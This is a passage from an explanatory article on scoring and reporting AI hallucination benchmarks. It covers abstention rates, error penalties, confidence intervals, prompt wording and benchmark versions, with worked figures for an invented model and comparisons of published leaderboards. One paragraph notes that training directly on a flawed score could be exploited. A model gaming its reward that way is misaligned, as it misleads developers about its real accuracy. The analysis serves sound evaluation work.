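The risk over the whole test is 33% (150 of the 460 answers were wrong), but that figure depends on the mix of questions. If only 10% of a service's questions are unanswerable, the same model would give 558 right answers and 126 wrong ones per thousand questions, for a risk of 18%. Readers can calculate this only because the table reports answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

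The last part of the table compares the model with two baselines at several error penalties.

| | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.31 | 0.16 | −0.14 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same model, made to answer everything | 0.34 | −0.32 | −1.64 |

The best possible score is 0.50, since half of the questions have no right answer. The invented model does better than refusing every question as long as the harm from a wrong answer is less than about twice the benefit of a right one (310 / 150 = 2.07).

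To get the always-answer baseline, the designer runs the test again and tells the model to give its best guess every time. In the example, the model gets 30 of the 130 answerable questions it had left unanswered right. A designer who can't do a second run can still calculate the range of possible scores. At L = 1, the always-answer score would be between −0.38, if the model got none of those 130 right, and −0.12, if it got them all right. Even −0.12 is below the 0.16 it scored with abstentions, so abstaining helped at that penalty however many of the 130 it would have guessed right.

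The intervals above treat the questions as independent, so they should be wider if several questions come from the same task. They also leave out grading errors and differences between runs of the same model.

Even a large test has a noticeable margin of error. AA-Omniscience v1.1 has 3,000 questions, each run once, so Fable 5.1's net score of 46 has a margin of about 3 points either way. Claude Opus 5.5 is second with 48, so the order of those two could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for Carbon's 6-point lead over Opus 5.5.

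### The prompt, the version and the settings

The exact instruction about abstaining belongs with the results, because changing it can affect them more than changing the model does. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions with one prompt and on 1.5% with another. Reporting only that the prompt allowed abstention isn't enough, since "say so if you don't know" and "a wrong answer loses one point" may produce different behaviour. For the invented model, the note under the table could read: "Give one name, number or date. If you cannot tell, write 'cannot tell'. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and 'cannot tell' scores 0."

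Artificial Analysis' methodology page names the grading model and the four possible grades for AA-Omniscience, but doesn't include the wording on abstention. The page does print the full instructions for another test, AA-Briefcase. Those instructions tell the model to abandon a task only if it is impossible, not because it is difficult.

Results also need a benchmark version and a date. Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience has half as many questions as version 1, and Artificial Analysis removed the ones that had become too easy. GPT-6 Astra led the old version in September with a net score of 44, but isn't in the top three of the new one. Composite scores can change even more abruptly. The same model, MiniCPM5-2B, scored 23 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index and 15 on version 4.2. Raschka's gallery handles this well by keeping scores from different index versions in separate fields and showing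 the date of the data.

The model's settings matter too. The leaderboard lists Fable 5.1 at different levels of reasoning effort and labels it "Default Fallback", which seems to mean that another model may reply when Fable 5.1 can't.

### The case for a single number

Readers can't tell which model is best from a table of four counts and five rates alone. Choosing a model requires weighing extra right answers against extra wrong ones, and training requires a single reward to maximise. If the benchmark doesn't supply a score, people will probably sort the table by one of its columns. A score with a stated error penalty of 1 is better than sorting by accuracy, which sets the penalty to zero, or by hallucination rate, which can put MiniCPM5-1B first.

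Artificial Analysis accepts that its index may not suit every use, but says it is more useful for comparing models than any other single measure. Even if that is true, a summary's usefulness depends on how it treats abstentions, and few readers of a total such as 26.0 will know that refusing to answer contributed to it.

The objection to any single number is that it builds in somebody's view of how much harm a wrong answer does. A quiz app and a hospital shouldn't use the same penalty. But this is a reason to state the penalty and publish several scores, not to publish none. The designer can choose one penalty for the headline and show the others next to it. For the invented model, everything essential fits into two lines:

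- Net score 0.16 at L = 1 (0.31 at L = 0, −0.14 at L = 3; refusing everything scores 0)
- Answerable: 310 right, 60 wrong, 120 abstentions, 10 incomplete. Unanswerable: 90 wrong, 405 abstentions, 5 incomplete

Publishing scores at several penalties lets each developer quote the one at which its own model wins. To limit this, it helps to choose the headline penalty before running any models and to print the penalty at which two leading models swap ranks. But if one model gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than another, it leads at every penalty.

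A score that developers may use as a training target must meet a stricter standard than one that only describes finished models. It should never fall when a model replaces an abstention with a right answer, or rise when a model replaces an abstention with a wrong one. The net score meets both conditions. The AA-Omniscience part of the Intelligence Index fails the first, as the example with Fable 5.1 shows. The effect on the whole index is small, but a training process that optimises the formula directly could still exploit this flaw.

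### What developers publish

Developers' own reports often give less than this. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* compares seven models, including several versions of GPT-5, on two sets of LongFact prompts and on FActScore's biographies, where the rates run from 3.7% to 37.7%. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* gives rates from 1.0% to 5.7% on the biographies for five models that could search the web.

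A tenfold difference between models is unlikely to come from abstention alone. But neither chart shows how many prompts each model refused or how many claims it made, so readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from writing less. In Becker and colleagues' test, the method with the higher precision refused half of the biographies. Printing the refusal rate and the average number of supported claims under each bar would show whether something similar happened here.

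OpenAI published fuller results in its September 2025 comparison of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA. It reported the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, from which readers can calculate the other rates.
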